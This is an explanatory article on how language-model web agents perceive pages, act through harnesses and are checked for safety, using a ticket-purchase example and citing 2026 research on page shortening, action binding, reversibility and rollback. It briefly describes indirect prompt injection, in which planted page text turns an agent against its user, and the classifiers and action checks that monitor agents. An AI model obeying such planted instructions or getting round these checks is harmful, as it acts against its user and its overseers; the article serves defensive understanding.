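# How language-model web agents are built and how their actions are checked for safety

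## What a web agent is and what its parts do

A web agent is a program in which a language model reads web pages and acts on them to complete a task that a person has described in ordinary words, such as comparing hotel prices, completing an application form or making a purchase. The agent opens pages, clicks, types and moves between sites until it finishes or gives up. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) describes such agents as translating a user's intent into actions that inspect or modify the state of a website. Safety is a practical matter because agents can make these modifications. A web agent that misreads a price may pay before the user can catch the mistake, while a chatbot that misreads it only gives the user a wrong answer, which they can ignore.

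The example throughout is a user asking an agent to buy a particular airline ticket, but only if it costs $600 or less.

### One step of the loop

Web agents work in a loop. Suppose the agent has reached the airline's checkout page, which shows a $580 total and a "Buy now" button.

The harness is the ordinary software around the model. It first captures the page as text, a screenshot or both, and this capture is called the observation. The harness passes the observation to the model with the user's instruction and some record of earlier steps. The model works out that $580 is below the limit and that the date is right, then writes an action, such as a click on element 14. The harness turns that text into a real click in the browser. The page sends the order to the airline's computers, receives a reply and replaces the checkout form with a confirmation. The harness captures the new page and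 the next step begins. According to *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the loop stops when the task is complete, when the agent cannot make further progress or when it decides to stop. Many harnesses also set a maximum number of steps.

Researchers write the model's part of a step as a short formula, with small variations from paper to paper:

aₜ = π(g, oₜ, hₜ)

Here g is the user's goal, oₜ the observation at step t, hₜ the history of earlier steps and aₜ the action. The policy π is the rule that turns the goal, observation and history into an action. *WebChallenger* (2026) describes the standard design, in which the policy is a single call to the model. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use* (Sager, Meyer and colleagues) adds that the policy is typically stochastic, so two runs with the same starting page and instruction can take different actions.

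Sager and colleagues also separate the observation oₜ from the state sₜ, which is everything true of the environment at that moment, whether or not the agent can see it. *A Survey of WebAgents* (Ning, Liang and colleagues, 2025) instead uses sₜ for what the agent observes and writes the next state as S(aₜ), a function of the agent's action alone. This convenient notation omits the facts that the agent sees only part of the environment and that the page can change when the agent has done nothing, both of which are important for safety.

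The common name for this pattern of alternating reasoning and action is ReAct. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* points out that, as a result, the agent's later actions remain unspecified until the observations come in. When the user asks for the ticket, there is therefore no list of clicks to approve in advance, and anyone checking the agent's actions has to do so during the run or afterwards.

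Systems also differ in what they count as one action. In *LoWAgent* (2026), a benchmark for agents working in several languages, a single action fills in and submits a whole form. In *WebChallenger*, one action may also trigger several browser operations. An inspector who sees one proposed action at a time might therefore be reviewing a single keystroke or an entire checkout.

### The model, the harness and the memory

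A web agent's model acts on the browser only through separate tools. *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control* (2026) describes an agent that fills in online surveys, in which the model produces a sequence of intended actions and the tools carry them out. The agent also has a prompt that governs how it approaches the survey and a memory that persists from one turn of the loop to the next.

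The permissions a browser extension requests give a fair idea of what a harness does. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome*, the help page for an extension that lets the Claude model work in a user's browser, lists one permission for reading the text of pages, another for clicking, typing and taking screenshots, and a third for opening, closing and switching tabs. The extension also requests the screen size so that clicks land in the right place. Every click the model proposes must pass through the harness, which is conventional code, so the harness is a natural place for developers to put a check.

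*GapLeak* (2026), a study of privacy risks, describes three ways that harnesses attach to the browser. BrowserUse, an open-source agent, launches its own browser and controls it through Playwright, a browser automation library. DoBrowser, a commercial Chrome extension, reads the tab the user has open. Agent-E, also open source, injects a JavaScript overlay into the page. An extension in the ticket buyer's everyday browser can act through accounts the buyer is already signed in to, which may have a saved card, whereas a freshly launched browser normally starts signed out.

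The harness also reports failures. If the model in *LoWAgent* outputs a click on an element that does not exist, the harness rejects the action and includes an error message in the next observation. This makes the mistake easy to catch, but a click on the wrong existing button produces no error.

Memory is whatever the agent carries from one step to the next. Suppose the agent finds the ticket for $640 on one site and $580 on another. Once it opens the second page, the first price is no longer in the observation, so the agent can compare the two only if it recorded the first. The simplest memory is the list of previous actions, which Ning and colleagues treat as short-term memory. Some agents keep more, such as AgentOccam, which maintains a plan that it can branch or revise, according to *Web$hell* (2026). In the *GapLeak* experiments, DoBrowser appeared to keep no plan from one turn to the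 next. The trajectory is the complete record of a run, including its observations, actions and final answer.

### How a web page works

When a browser opens a page, it downloads a text file written in HTML and turns it into a tree of elements such as headings, price labels, input fields and buttons. The browser draws the visible page from this tree, which is called the document object model (DOM). Many agents read the DOM, or a shorter tree that browsers derive from it for screen readers.

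The DOM can change after the page loads. Pages carry scripts, small programs that the browser runs, which can add, delete or rewrite elements at any time. A script on the checkout page might fetch a new fare every thirty seconds, open a box offering travel insurance or keep the "Buy now" button inactive until the user accepts the terms. Jiang and colleagues note that scripts, timers and network responses change the page independently of the agent, and that no standard mechanism lets an outside program freeze the page while it decides what to do. A model may need several seconds to choose an action, and in that time the fare can rise from $580 to $620 while the button stays in the same place.

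The server, the airline's own computer, holds the fares, seats and orders. The price on the screen is a copy that the server sent earlier. Clicking "Buy now" makes the browser send a request, and the purchase takes place when the server accepts it. Closing the tab afterwards does not cancel the purchase. An order may exist even if the page still shows the checkout form, because the server can record the order before its reply reaches the browser. The hidden state consists of facts like these, which matter to the task but do not appear in the current observation.

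Browsers tell one site from another by origin, the combination of protocol, host and port. An airline's checkout page and the payment company's form embedded in it usually come from different hosts, and so have different origins. By default, a browser prevents a script from one origin from reading a page that belongs to another. This rule keeps a shop's page from reading the customer's email in the next tab. A web agent, however, can read pages from several origins. According to Anthropic's help page, Claude can view and interact with all the tabs in its group at once, so the same model may read both the shop's page and the mailbox, and information can pass between them through the model.

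### Three jobs of checking

*A platform-aware survey of execution, verification, and risk* (Wu and Yang, 2026) lists verification among the basic layers of an agent, along with observation, planning, memory and execution. It describes a shift in research from predicting the next action towards dependable execution, with more attention to outcomes. But "checking" an agent can mean quite different jobs, and a system that does one well may be useless for another.

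A verifier judges whether the agent did the task, usually after the run is over. For the ticket, it would check the trajectory, and if possible the airline's records, to decide whether the user now holds the right ticket at no more than $600. It should also pass a run in which every fare was above $600 and the agent bought nothing, since that is what the user asked for. A verifier that only looks for a confirmation page would fail that run. Developers use verifiers to score and train agents, but a verdict given after the run comes too late to prevent a wrong purchase.

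An action check examines a single proposed action before the harness carries it out, and then allows it, blocks it or asks the user. For a click on "Buy now", it uses the proposed click, the page and the instruction, and it has to decide while the page is still live. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* describes a classifier, a model trained to sort inputs into categories, that examines each action for safety and for whether it matches the user's request. Jiang and colleagues built a narrower check that looks only at whether the page has changed since the observation in ways that could affect the pending action. If it has, the check aborts the action and notifies the user. This check would detect a change in the total, but it does not assess whether the purchase is a good idea.

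A monitor is any process that watches an agent and can warn, stop the agent or call a person. An action check is one kind of monitor. Other monitors follow the run over time and look for signs that no single action would reveal, such as a fourth attempt to submit the same payment form. Others examine the content the model reads rather than the actions it proposes. For example, Anthropic runs a classifier on incoming content, in addition to its classifier on actions, to catch indirect prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in a page to turn the agent against its user.

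The verifier and the action check can give different results in ordinary cases. Suppose the agent buys the ticket for $580 but also accepts a paid membership in the airline's club along the way. A verifier that checks only the ticket will pass the run, although an action check should have stopped the agent at the membership box. In another run, the agent clicks harmlessly through search results for ten minutes and never finds the fare. The verifier should fail that run, even though none of its actions should have been blocked.

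Acting and checking are less clearly separated in some agents. After each action, Agent-E compares the page before and after and describes the change to its browsing component, so that the agent can backtrack if the action did not have the expected effect. The agent is verifying a single step for its own use. Because this check runs after the action, it can reveal a failed click but cannot prevent a payment.

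### From WebGPT to the agents of late 2026

This line of work began with OpenAI's WebGPT (2021), which used a text-based browser to search for and quote sources when answering questions, but did not have to buy or submit anything. WebShop (2022) added purchasing, in a simulated store where an agent had to find and order a product that matched an instruction. WebArena (2023) gave agents working copies of several kinds of website, including a shop and a forum, which researchers could run themselves and reset after each test. WebVoyager (2024) moved to live websites and combined page text with screenshots in which boxes marked the elements the agent could use. Scores from those years are now only of historical interest. On Mind2Web, a 2023 collection of tasks from real websites, Sager and colleagues report success rates below 10% for early text-based agents and up to 38% for later ones that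 used images.

By December 2026, web agents had become a feature of ordinary browsers. Google launched auto browse, which runs on its Gemini models, in Chrome on 28 January, according to Bloomberg's *Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026). At first, only US subscribers to the two most expensive plans could use it. In early December, Google extended it to the cheaper AI Plus plan in the United States and India, according to *Chrome’s auto browse feature is coming to the cheaper AI Plus tier* (McNeal, 2026). Claude in Chrome is available on every paid Claude plan. OpenAI released a separate browser, ChatGPT Atlas, in October 2025, but *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* set 9 August 2026 as its last day and directed users to the ChatGPT desktop app and a Chrome extension. In that extension, ChatGPT's Work mode can fill in forms and send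 messages in open tabs, while Chat mode can only read them, according to *ChatGPT gains control of Chrome tabs to fill forms and send messages* (Rijo, 2026). OpenAI also sells a more independent assistant called Dots, which can sign in to websites and now comes with the Plus subscription, according to OpenAI's 2 December announcement, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*.

Companies still involve the user in steps such as the ticket purchase. Google's *The new era of browsing* states that auto browse should pause and ask for confirmation, or have the user finish the step, for tasks such as making a purchase or posting on social media. With OpenAI's payment feature, the user checks the item, the total and the card for each purchase and confirms with a face scan or fingerprint, according to *OpenAI把主动型个人助理Dots推向ChatGPT Plus用户，可盯账单降价并在授权后付款* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.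 The article also reports results from ShellBench, a November 2026 benchmark based on more than 10 million anonymised real interactions. Even the most advanced models it tested, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, failed more than a third of the time. ShellBench covers everyday agent work, not just browsing, so the figure is only a rough guide to how often an agent would fail in a browser.

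## What the agent is shown: page text, accessibility trees and screenshots

The harness's designer decides how much of the page goes into each observation. Suppose the airline's checkout page shows a $580 total at the top and, below the "Buy now" button, a line of small print about a $25 card fee. The fee brings the ticket to $605, over the user's $600 limit. The agent can respect the limit only if the observation includes the small print.

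### One page in five forms

The fullest text form is the raw DOM, which the harness writes out as HTML with every element, its attributes and often its styling rules. A much shortened version of the ticket page might look like this:

```
<p>Lisbon to Boston, 14 March</p>
<p>Total <b>$580</b></p>
<button class="icon-bin"></button>
<button class="btn-main">Buy now</button>
<p class="small">Card fee of $25 added at payment</p>
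<div style="position:fixed; bottom:0; z-index:99">
  We use cookies <button>Accept</button>
</div>
```

Real pages are far bigger. Kwon and Lee (2026), in *Region4Web*, counted an average of 2,473 DOM nodes per page in Mind2Web.

The accessibility tree, which browsers build for screen readers, gives each element a role, such as button or heading, along with its label and its current state. BrowserGym, a research framework for running web agents, discards entries with no accessible content and writes each of the rest on its own line, starting with an identifier that the model can use in its actions:

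```
[11] StaticText "Lisbon to Boston, 14 March"
[12] StaticText "Total $580"
[13] button ""
[14] button "Buy now"
[15] StaticText "Card fee of $25 added at payment"
[16] StaticText "We use cookies"
[17] button "Accept"
```

A screenshot is an image of the rendered page, normally only the part inside the browser window. Here it might show the route, the total, a small bin icon and a cookie banner over the "Buy now" button, but not the card fee, which is further down the page. The model usually replies with the pixel coordinates to click. *WebFovea* (2026) classifies Claude's and Gemini's computer-use systems as screenshot-based, and Browser Use and Agent-E as agents that read a list of elements from the DOM.

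In a numbered screenshot, which researchers call a set-of-marks, the harness draws a numbered box around each interactive element it finds in the DOM. The model can then identify an element by its number instead of estimating its coordinates.

Many agents use both text and images. The prompt in *Evaluating Long-Context Reasoning in LLM-Based WebAgents* (2025) includes an accessibility tree, a screenshot labeled with numbers that match the tree's identifiers, and a warning that some identifiers may be missing from the image.

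### What each form keeps and loses

For the ticket page, the differences come down to a few facts:

| Fact | HTML with styling | Accessibility tree | Screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| The total is $580 | Present | Present | Present |
| A $25 fee applies, below the window's edge | Present | Present if the harness includes off-screen elements | Absent until the agent scrolls |
| A banner covers "Buy now" | Can be inferred from position and stacking order | Absent | Visible |
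| The unlabelled button deletes the booking | Hinted at by the class name "icon-bin" | Absent | Suggested by the bin icon |

Text has a clear advantage for anything off-screen. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026), a study of how websites can recognise agents, notes that a vision-based agent may have to scroll and look again before it can select a button that a text-based agent already has in its list. But Yeh and Chang (2026), in *PagePilot for Web Automation Based on Multi-Agent Architecture*, note that an agent that relies on text can miss how a list is sorted by price or which option is selected, because pages tend to show these visually. Their agent gets a text digest of the whole page and a numbered screenshot. The prompt also states how much of the page is in view, for instance from 0% to 42%, which indicates that more lies below.

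Screenshots also show when one page element covers another. *RADAR* (2026), an assessment of how well agents can use websites, includes a visual mode partly to catch misleading layouts and content hidden under overlays, which DOM-based runs might miss.

Labels are a weak point of the accessibility tree because its quality depends on the site's developers. According to *Building Browser Agents* (2025), many sites fall short of accessibility guidelines because their developers did not put in the extra work, so agent builders add screenshots. Some controls are missing from the text altogether. For example, a seat map may be a canvas, a single surface on which a script draws the seats, so an agent cannot list the seats as separate elements. *Probe to Act* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls such controls "ghost elements". It also notes that numbered boxes clutter dense pages and cover parts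 of them, which could include the price.

These formats differ greatly in cost. Models read text in tokens, which are fragments of words, and providers usually charge by the token. *Read More, Think More* (Enomoto, Obara and colleagues, 2026) measured the average input per step on WorkArena, a set of office tasks on the ServiceNow business platform. With GPT-5.1, the accessibility tree took 6,720 tokens, and adding a screenshot raised that to 7,446. HTML with layout information took 56,653 tokens, more than eight times as many as the tree alone. The number of tokens an image uses varies with the model and the resolution.

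### Why harnesses shorten the page

WorkArena's HTML pages range from 40,000 to 500,000 tokens. Early models could not accept inputs that long. Some newer models can, but developers still shorten pages because irrelevant text can distract the model, and the model has to process the page again at every step.

A common approach is to score each element separately. In MindAct, an early example, a small model rates how relevant each HTML element is to the task, and the main model receives only the highest-rated ones. Another option is to shorten the history. Enomoto and colleagues found that including the full accessibility trees of the last nine steps increased the input to 39,011 tokens, while including only the changes between steps reduced it to 13,670. GPT-5.1 at its high reasoning setting succeeded on 58.8% of tasks with either form of history and 55.8% with none.

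Two systems from 2026 shorten the page by group instead of by element.

### Region4Web: grouping elements by purpose

Kwon and Lee observe that page elements make sense together. For example, a picture, a name, a price and an "Add to cart" button form a product card. A model given a plain list of elements has to work out the grouping at every step. Region4Web finds these groups, and a companion system, PageDigest, decides which of them the model reads in full.

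The first stage splits the accessibility tree. Working upwards from the smallest elements, a small neural network scores each link between a parent v and its child c:

ŷ(v, c) = EdgeClassifier(x_v, r_c, r̄)

Here x_v describes the parent, including its role, its depth in the tree and its number of children, r_c represents the child and everything already merged into it, and r̄ is the average of r_c over the parent's children. If the score reaches 0.55, the program cuts the link and the child's branch becomes its own region. Otherwise the child joins its parent's region.

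In the second stage, a small language model describes each region's purpose and current state. For one region of a test shop, the purpose is "product card", and the state includes a price of $14.47 and the available buttons.

PageDigest then shows these descriptions to the agent's main model, along with the task and the actions so far, and the model picks the regions it needs. It receives those regions as ordinary accessibility text, with identifiers it can use to click elements. For every other region, it gets only the purpose.

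PageDigest repeats this process when the web address changes. While the agent stays on the same page, PageDigest instead compares the current tree with the one from when the agent arrived, deletes elements that have gone, corrects changed values and lists new elements in a separate group. Kwon and Lee justify this approach with Mind2Web data, in which 78% of consecutive pairs of actions took place on one page, and 52.9% of steps within a page added or removed no DOM elements. The model can also call view_all, which reveals the whole page until the agent leaves it.

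Kwon and Lee tested PageDigest on WebArena's 812 tasks with four models, using the same models with the ordinary accessibility tree as the baseline. The average observation fell by 43%, from 6,437 to 3,671 tokens, and success rose by an average of 2.3 percentage points. GPT-5.1 went from 45.2% to 47.5% overall, but its success fell by 4.6 points on the forum tasks, and Qwen3.5-27B's fell by 7.6 points on the shop administration tasks. The token reduction over a whole task was smaller, at 25% for the median task with GPT-5.1, because choosing regions and calling view_all also use tokens.

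How well this would carry over to the open web is uncertain, because WebArena's pages all have accessibility trees of consistent quality. Kwon and Lee had GPT-5-mini divide 21,967 real pages into regions and then check its own divisions, and only 9.3% of the pages passed. They trained on the pages that passed and attribute the failures mainly to the untidiness of real websites, which a deployed agent would have to handle.

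### PageMem: a table of contents for the page

*WebChallenger* replaces the flat page with a hierarchy called PageMem, in which a website contains pages, pages contain sections, and sections contain interactive elements. The model first reads the section summaries, then opens only the sections it needs.

The program divides the page into sections by fixed rules. It descends through the DOM and stops at a natural unit, such as a form, a table or a paragraph, or at any block small enough to read in one go. It treats four or more neighbouring elements of the same kind, such as a column of flight results, as one list. A model then writes a one-sentence summary of each section.

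At each step, the agent turns these sections into an observation through three kinds of model call:

1. The model reads the section summaries, the task and the history, and selects the sections that seem relevant.
2. For each selected section, the model reads the full accessibility text and descriptions of any sizeable images, and extracts the details that matter for the task. It goes through long lists 25 items at a time and can stop early once it has found what it needs.
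3. The model condenses the extracts into one paragraph about the page.

The model uses this paragraph and a list of possible actions to choose its next move. The agent also has a map of the site that contains section summaries. A crawler builds the map before the first task by clicking through the site's pages.

WebChallenger completed 56.3% of WebArena's tasks using GLM-4-32B, an open-weight model, and a small vision model to describe images. The best earlier agent built on an open model completed 48.4%, and OpenAI's computer-using agent completed 58.1%. WebChallenger also completed 51.0% of tasks on the live sites of Online-Mind2Web, 70.9% on WorkArena and 48.7% on VisualWebArena, whose tasks require understanding images.

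In a further test on 165 WebArena tasks, the researchers replaced the three steps with a single prompt containing the full accessibility tree, and success fell from 58.8% to 41.2%. They also cut the history down to a list of past actions, so the loss of reading by section may not account for the whole difference.

The average prompt was much shorter with PageMem, at 1,850 tokens against 8,793, which makes each reading easier for a modest model. But the agent made many more model calls, so it used more tokens in total, 47.0 million against 36.0 million.

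### The fact that gets cut

Either system could hide the card fee from the model. Suppose Region4Web puts the small print in its own region and describes that region's purpose as "payment terms". If the model does not select the region, it receives that description but not the $25 fee. In one of Kwon and Lee's own examples, a region on a shop's dashboard has the purpose "Average order value display", but the value itself appears only in the state summary, which is dropped if the region is not selected.

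In PageMem, the fee is lost unless the model selects the right section, includes the fee in its extract and then keeps it in the final paragraph. Dialog boxes add another risk because the agent reads only the dialog when one is open. If the dialog shows "Confirm purchase?" without repeating the total, the agent has to rely on what it noted earlier.

Stored summaries can also be out of date. PageMem rewrites an ordinary section's summary only after three or more interactive elements have appeared or disappeared, and a price is usually plain text. A fare could therefore rise from $580 to $620 without the summary changing. The agent would see the new fare if it opened the section, but the old summary might lead it to skip that section.

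Kwon and Lee examined 50 failed runs and found that the model had missed a relevant region of the page in 10% of them. Mistakes in dividing the page accounted for another 2%, and mistakes in describing it for 2% more. These rates are modest, but they cover only runs that failed the benchmark. A run that completes a purchase but ignores a fee might count as a success if the benchmark checks only that the order was placed.

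A safety check that reads the same shortened page as the model will miss the same facts. But the harness can still read the whole DOM, so at a payment step it could give the check the full page, or at least every amount of money on it. Doing this at every click would take a lot of compute, but an agent makes few payments.

Stronger models may also need less shortening. In Enomoto and colleagues' tests, replacing the accessibility tree with full HTML raised GPT-5.1's success on WorkArena from 55.8% to 73.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 52.4% to 67.0%. Most weaker models got worse, and gpt-oss-20b fell from 46.4% to 27.6%, partly because it more often tried to click elements that did not exist. With full HTML, the stronger models made fewer clicks that were blocked by an overlapping element. Enomoto and colleagues suspect these models used the styling rules to work out which element was on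 top, but they did not test this by removing the rules.

The benefit was mostly in filtering and sorting lists and reading charts. HTML made almost no difference to GPT-5.1 or Claude on ordering tasks, which are the closest to buying a ticket. All the tasks were also on one platform, so the result is not yet a general rule, but it is a reason to test full pages with current models.

### Text against pixels

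Researchers differ in what they show the agent. *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark that spans phones, desktops and the web, uses only screenshots for its main results because not every application provides a clean accessibility tree. Kwon and Lee use only the accessibility tree.

Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026) made the most careful comparison in *Routing Is Least Learnable Where It Is Most Valuable*. They tested six kinds of observation in eight combinations of site and model, changing only what the agent was shown and how its prompt described this. Text with a numbered screenshot led by 8 to 10 points on a classified-ads site, while text without images led by about 5 points on WebArena's forum. The differences in the other five combinations were too small to distinguish from chance.

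Chance plays a large part in such tests. When Wei and colleagues reran the same agent on the same classified-ads tasks, between 12% and 14% of the outcomes changed. Region4Web's average gain of 2.3 points is small compared with that variation, although all four of its models improved. When the researchers shuffled the arbitrary identifying numbers in the accessibility tree without changing the page, the larger of two models chose a different element on 12.5% of steps and the smaller on 20%. Browsers can also reassign these numbers between captures, which is another reason an action may no longer match the page.

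Agents given text coped better with changes in a site's design than agents given screenshots. *TimeWarp* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) tested agents on a wiki, a news site and a shop, each built in six designs from different periods of the web, with the same content and tasks. With the accessibility tree, the Qwen-3 VL 8B model's success rate ranged from 19.4% to 27.5% across the designs. With numbered screenshots, it ranged from 2.6% to 21.4%, and with plain screenshots it was below 2% on every design. The models tested were small, with at most 12 billion parameters. People completed 97.1% of the tasks.

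An agent that works from a screenshot alone usually has to click by coordinates, and Wei and colleagues found that such clicks reached their target far less often than clicks by element number. Scores for plain screenshots therefore depend on how accurately the agent clicks as well as how well it reads the image, so a low score does not prove that the image lacked the necessary information.

Li and colleagues let the model consult both views when it is unsure. Before acting, it can have the harness outline a DOM element on the screenshot or list the elements inside a chosen part of the image. It can also mark a control missing from the DOM, or save a short note such as a verified price. On the ticket page, outlining element 14 would show the cookie banner lying across it. The technique raised Gemini-3-Pro's success rate on VisualWebArena from 54.1%, with the usual combination of text and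 numbered screenshot, to 61.2%. VisualWebArena favours methods that make better use of images, and the technique brought proprietary models no consistent gain on WebArena or Online-Mind2Web.

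## What the agent can do: clicks, scripts, site tools and undoing mistakes

Once the model decides to buy the ticket, it has to specify its target in a form the harness can act on. That form determines what the agent will press if the page has shifted in the meantime, and it affects how much anyone inspecting the action can tell about it before it runs.

### Four ways to press "Buy now"

Jiang and colleagues sort web agents' actions into operations on page elements, mouse and keyboard input, and scripts. During 2026 browsers began testing another type, in which the website itself offers functions for agents to call. The scheme for this is WebMCP, a proposed web standard. The same purchase looks different in each form:

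| Action type | Command | What the command refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Element operation | `click(14)` | The element the harness recorded as number 14 |
| Mouse event | `mouse_click(640, 420)` | Whatever is on top at that point in the window |
| Script | `document.querySelector(".btn-main").click()` | The first element in the DOM with the class "btn-main" |
| Site tool | `book_flight({flightId: "LB-0314", passengers: 1})` | A function in the page's own code, and the flight with that ID |

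Harnesses usually carry out an element operation by moving the mouse to the element's current position. Playwright first checks that nothing is covering the element. The script in the table skips that check and presses the button even if a cookie banner covers it. A different script could send the order straight to the airline's server without using the button, so a safety check that looked only at clicks would miss the purchase.

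It is also hard to tell what a script will do by looking at it. Similarly, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) warn in *Can You Undo It?* that a database query beginning with SELECT, the usual command for reading data, can call functions that change things.

Even so, scripts are a standard part of some harnesses. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) lists the 21 tools that its agents received from Playwright MCP. This server lets models use Playwright through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for connecting models to tools. One of the tools, `browser_click`, clicks on page elements, and two others run code. The researchers left off the option to click at screen coordinates.

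### Binding

The binding of an action is the concrete element or value it refers to when the harness carries it out. Jiang and colleagues write this as Bind(a, s), a function of the action a and the page state s. If s_c is the state when the agent captured its observation and s_u the state when the action arrives, the action has gone astray when:

s_c ≠ s_u and Bind(a, s_c) ≠ Bind(a, s_u)

Suppose the "Buy now" button is 400 to 440 pixels from the top of the window, with an "Add insurance" button just above it, at 340 to 380. The model chooses to click at (640, 420). Before the click arrives, a notice 60 pixels tall loads at the top of the page and pushes everything down. "Add insurance" now occupies 400 to 440, and the two kinds of command come apart:

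| Command | Binding before the shift | Binding after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| `mouse_click(640, 420)` | "Buy now" | "Add insurance" |
| `click(14)` | "Buy now" | "Buy now", now 60 pixels lower |

A command that refers to an element can fail where a click at coordinates would not. If a script on the page adds an invisible button with the class "btn-main" earlier in the DOM, the script command in the first table will press that button instead, even though nothing on the screen has moved. Both kinds of command can fail when something new covers the target. Jiang and colleagues show an advertisement on the Forbes home page that loads late and slides over the area a reader would click. A click at fixed coordinates would hit the advertisement, and so would a click from a harness that sends the mouse to the element's position without checking for overlaps.

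In *Task-State Governance*, Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026) describe a prototype, TaskVM, that finds a target by what a person could see, such as the text beside it, its position relative to other items and the look of its icon, instead of by fixed coordinates or internal identifiers. They argue that a site can rearrange its internal structure without changing its appearance, which breaks any action tied to that structure. Visible clues can be ambiguous, though, since a page of search results may show twenty identical "Select" buttons.

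None of these methods helps if the fare rises from $580 to $620 and the button stays where it is. Jiang and colleagues treat this as the same kind of failure, because their definition covers values as well as elements. But the $580 appears only in the model's reasoning, not in `click(14)`, so the harness could confirm that element 14 is still the "Buy now" button and still buy a ticket that is over the limit.

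### Reversible, costly and irreversible actions

Yang and colleagues classify actions by whether and how they can be undone. A reversible action can be undone completely. For example, the agent can clear a draft or untick a box on a form it has not submitted. A compensatable action has lasting effects that a further action can counterbalance, as when the agent sends a cancellation message after a mistaken notification. An irreversible action, such as a completed payment, can be neither undone nor counterbalanced.

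Waghmare and Sufi use five classes, from R0 for actions that change nothing to R4 for irreversible ones. R2 covers actions where a known further step reaches an acceptable result at a limited cost, and R3 covers those where recovery needs a person, an outside process or an unpredictable amount of effort. The class of a "Buy now" click on an airline ticket depends on the fare rules, which may not be on the checkout page. A fare with free cancellation for 24 hours would be R2, one that the airline refunds only after a phone call would be R3, and a non-refundable one would probably be R4.

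They set three conditions for restoring things exactly as they were:

- A complete record of the earlier state exists.
- The agent or its user already has the authority to put that state back, without anyone else's help.
- Nobody outside has seen the change, received it or acted on it.

The purchase fails the last two. The user can ask the airline to cancel the order but cannot delete it from the airline's database, and the airline and the bank have both acted on it.

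Whether closing a tab can be undone depends on the page. Waghmare and Sufi typed text into test pages, closed the tab and then restored it. Chromium and Firefox brought back the text in a plain text box, Safari returned the box empty, and all three lost the text in a rich-text editor. A developer therefore cannot label "close tab" as safe or unsafe for every page. The browsers ran in different setups, so the test does not establish that Safari itself caused the loss in the plain text box.

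Undoing an action can also do damage. In another of their tests, someone else edited a file after the agent did, and restoring the agent's saved copy erased the later edit in every case. A more careful method merged the two versions when the edits were in separate paragraphs and stopped when they touched the same line.

An undo often has to be prepared before the action runs. In *CoAgent* (2026), a system for coordinating several agents, each tool has one part that saves what a reversal will need, a second that makes the change and a third that can reverse it. The developers mark payments and external emails as unrecoverable, since no preparation would make them reversible. A web agent can save less, because it cannot copy an airline's database before changing a booking. At best, it can record the old values that the page displays.

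### Why the back button does not cancel an order

After an agent buys a plane ticket, pressing the back button only makes the browser show the previous page, either from memory or by downloading it again. This does not cancel the order with the airline. The checkout form may reappear with the same total and button, and an agent that concludes from this that the order was never placed may buy a second ticket.

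*Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's epistemic state, meaning its context and beliefs, from the world state, meaning the changes its actions have made outside it. Software can always restore the epistemic state to an earlier point, but whether it can restore the world state depends on which actions the agent took.

Restoring an agent's earlier state without undoing its effects on outside services can make matters worse. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, warns that an agent restored from a saved checkpoint tends to word its requests slightly differently, so the outside service treats them as new. The agent may then send a payment again. To prevent this, the survey describes keeping a record of irreversible effects and reusing their results instead of repeating the requests. Of the 435 works in the survey, 27 offered a rollback mechanism.

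### WebRollback: returning to an earlier page

Many web agents can go back one page at a time. *WebRollback* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent go back several steps at once, and the model decides when to do so.

After each action, a critique module (a separate call to the language model) evaluates the new page and chooses whether to continue or roll back. For a rollback, another call selects one state from the list of earlier states. The harness records the web address at every step, so it loads the address for the selected state and deletes the later steps from the trajectory, and the agent continues from there.

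Zhang and colleagues compared this with a one-way agent, which had only the ordinary back action, and with best-first search, which scores each state and moves to the one with the highest score. They used tasks on live websites and averaged three runs. These are the shares of tasks completed in full:

| Model and benchmark | One-way | Best-first | WebRollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, Mind2Web-Live | 20.9% | 21.2% | 24.1% |
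| Llama 3.3 70B, WebVoyager | 38.1% | 39.8% | 44.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B, Mind2Web-Live | 24.5% | 23.8% | 27.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B, WebVoyager | 49.6% | 48.0% | 51.9% |

The last gain is smaller than the variation between runs, roughly 4 points. On 100 tasks with GPT-4o, completion rose from 38.5% to 43.5%. On Mind2Web-Live, best-first search earned slightly more partial credit than WebRollback with both models in the table. GPT-4o also judged the results, and all the models are now old, so the size of the benefit for current agents is unknown.

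Zhang and colleagues explain that the one-way agent often got stuck and wasted steps finding its way out. By their measure, 19% of its runs needed this kind of recovery, compared with 7% with WebRollback. Best-first search switched between states too often, because a page on the right path often shows no sign yet that it leads to the goal. With Llama on Mind2Web-Live, it switched 8.1 times per task, compared with 5.0 for WebRollback.

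WebRollback is therefore a way to search a site and offers little protection against harmful actions. Loading an old address restores only what the address determines. In Waghmare and Sufi's browser tests, loading a page afresh lost unsaved text in all three browsers unless the page had stored every change. A half-completed passenger form would therefore probably come back blank.

The airline's server would also keep anything the agent had already sent. Suppose the agent adds insurance to the basket, decides this was a mistake and rolls back to the list of flights. The insurance is still in the basket, but the trajectory no longer includes the step that added it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot revert payments or emails and suggest that agents take more care before such steps.

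TaskVM tries to reverse the effects themselves. It works through its list of completed actions and carries out opposite ones in the interface, such as unticking a box or sending a cancellation note. If an action is irreversible, it tells the user and does not offer an undo. In tests it restored the earlier state in 4 of 6 trials, while two ordinary agents running the same model did so in 0 of 3 and 0 of 5. The ordinary agents had no restore command, so the results are better evidence that having one helps than that TaskVM's is reliable.

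### Tools that a website declares

With WebMCP, a page registers each function it wants to offer to agents. The example that Klepper and Beaufort (2026), in *Imperative API*, give for Chrome happens to be a flight booking. In simplified form:

```
registerTool({
  name: "book_flight",
  description: "Book a flight",
  inputSchema: { flightId: string, passengers: number },
  annotations: { readOnlyHint: false, consequentialHint: true },
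  execute: (the site's own booking code)
})
```

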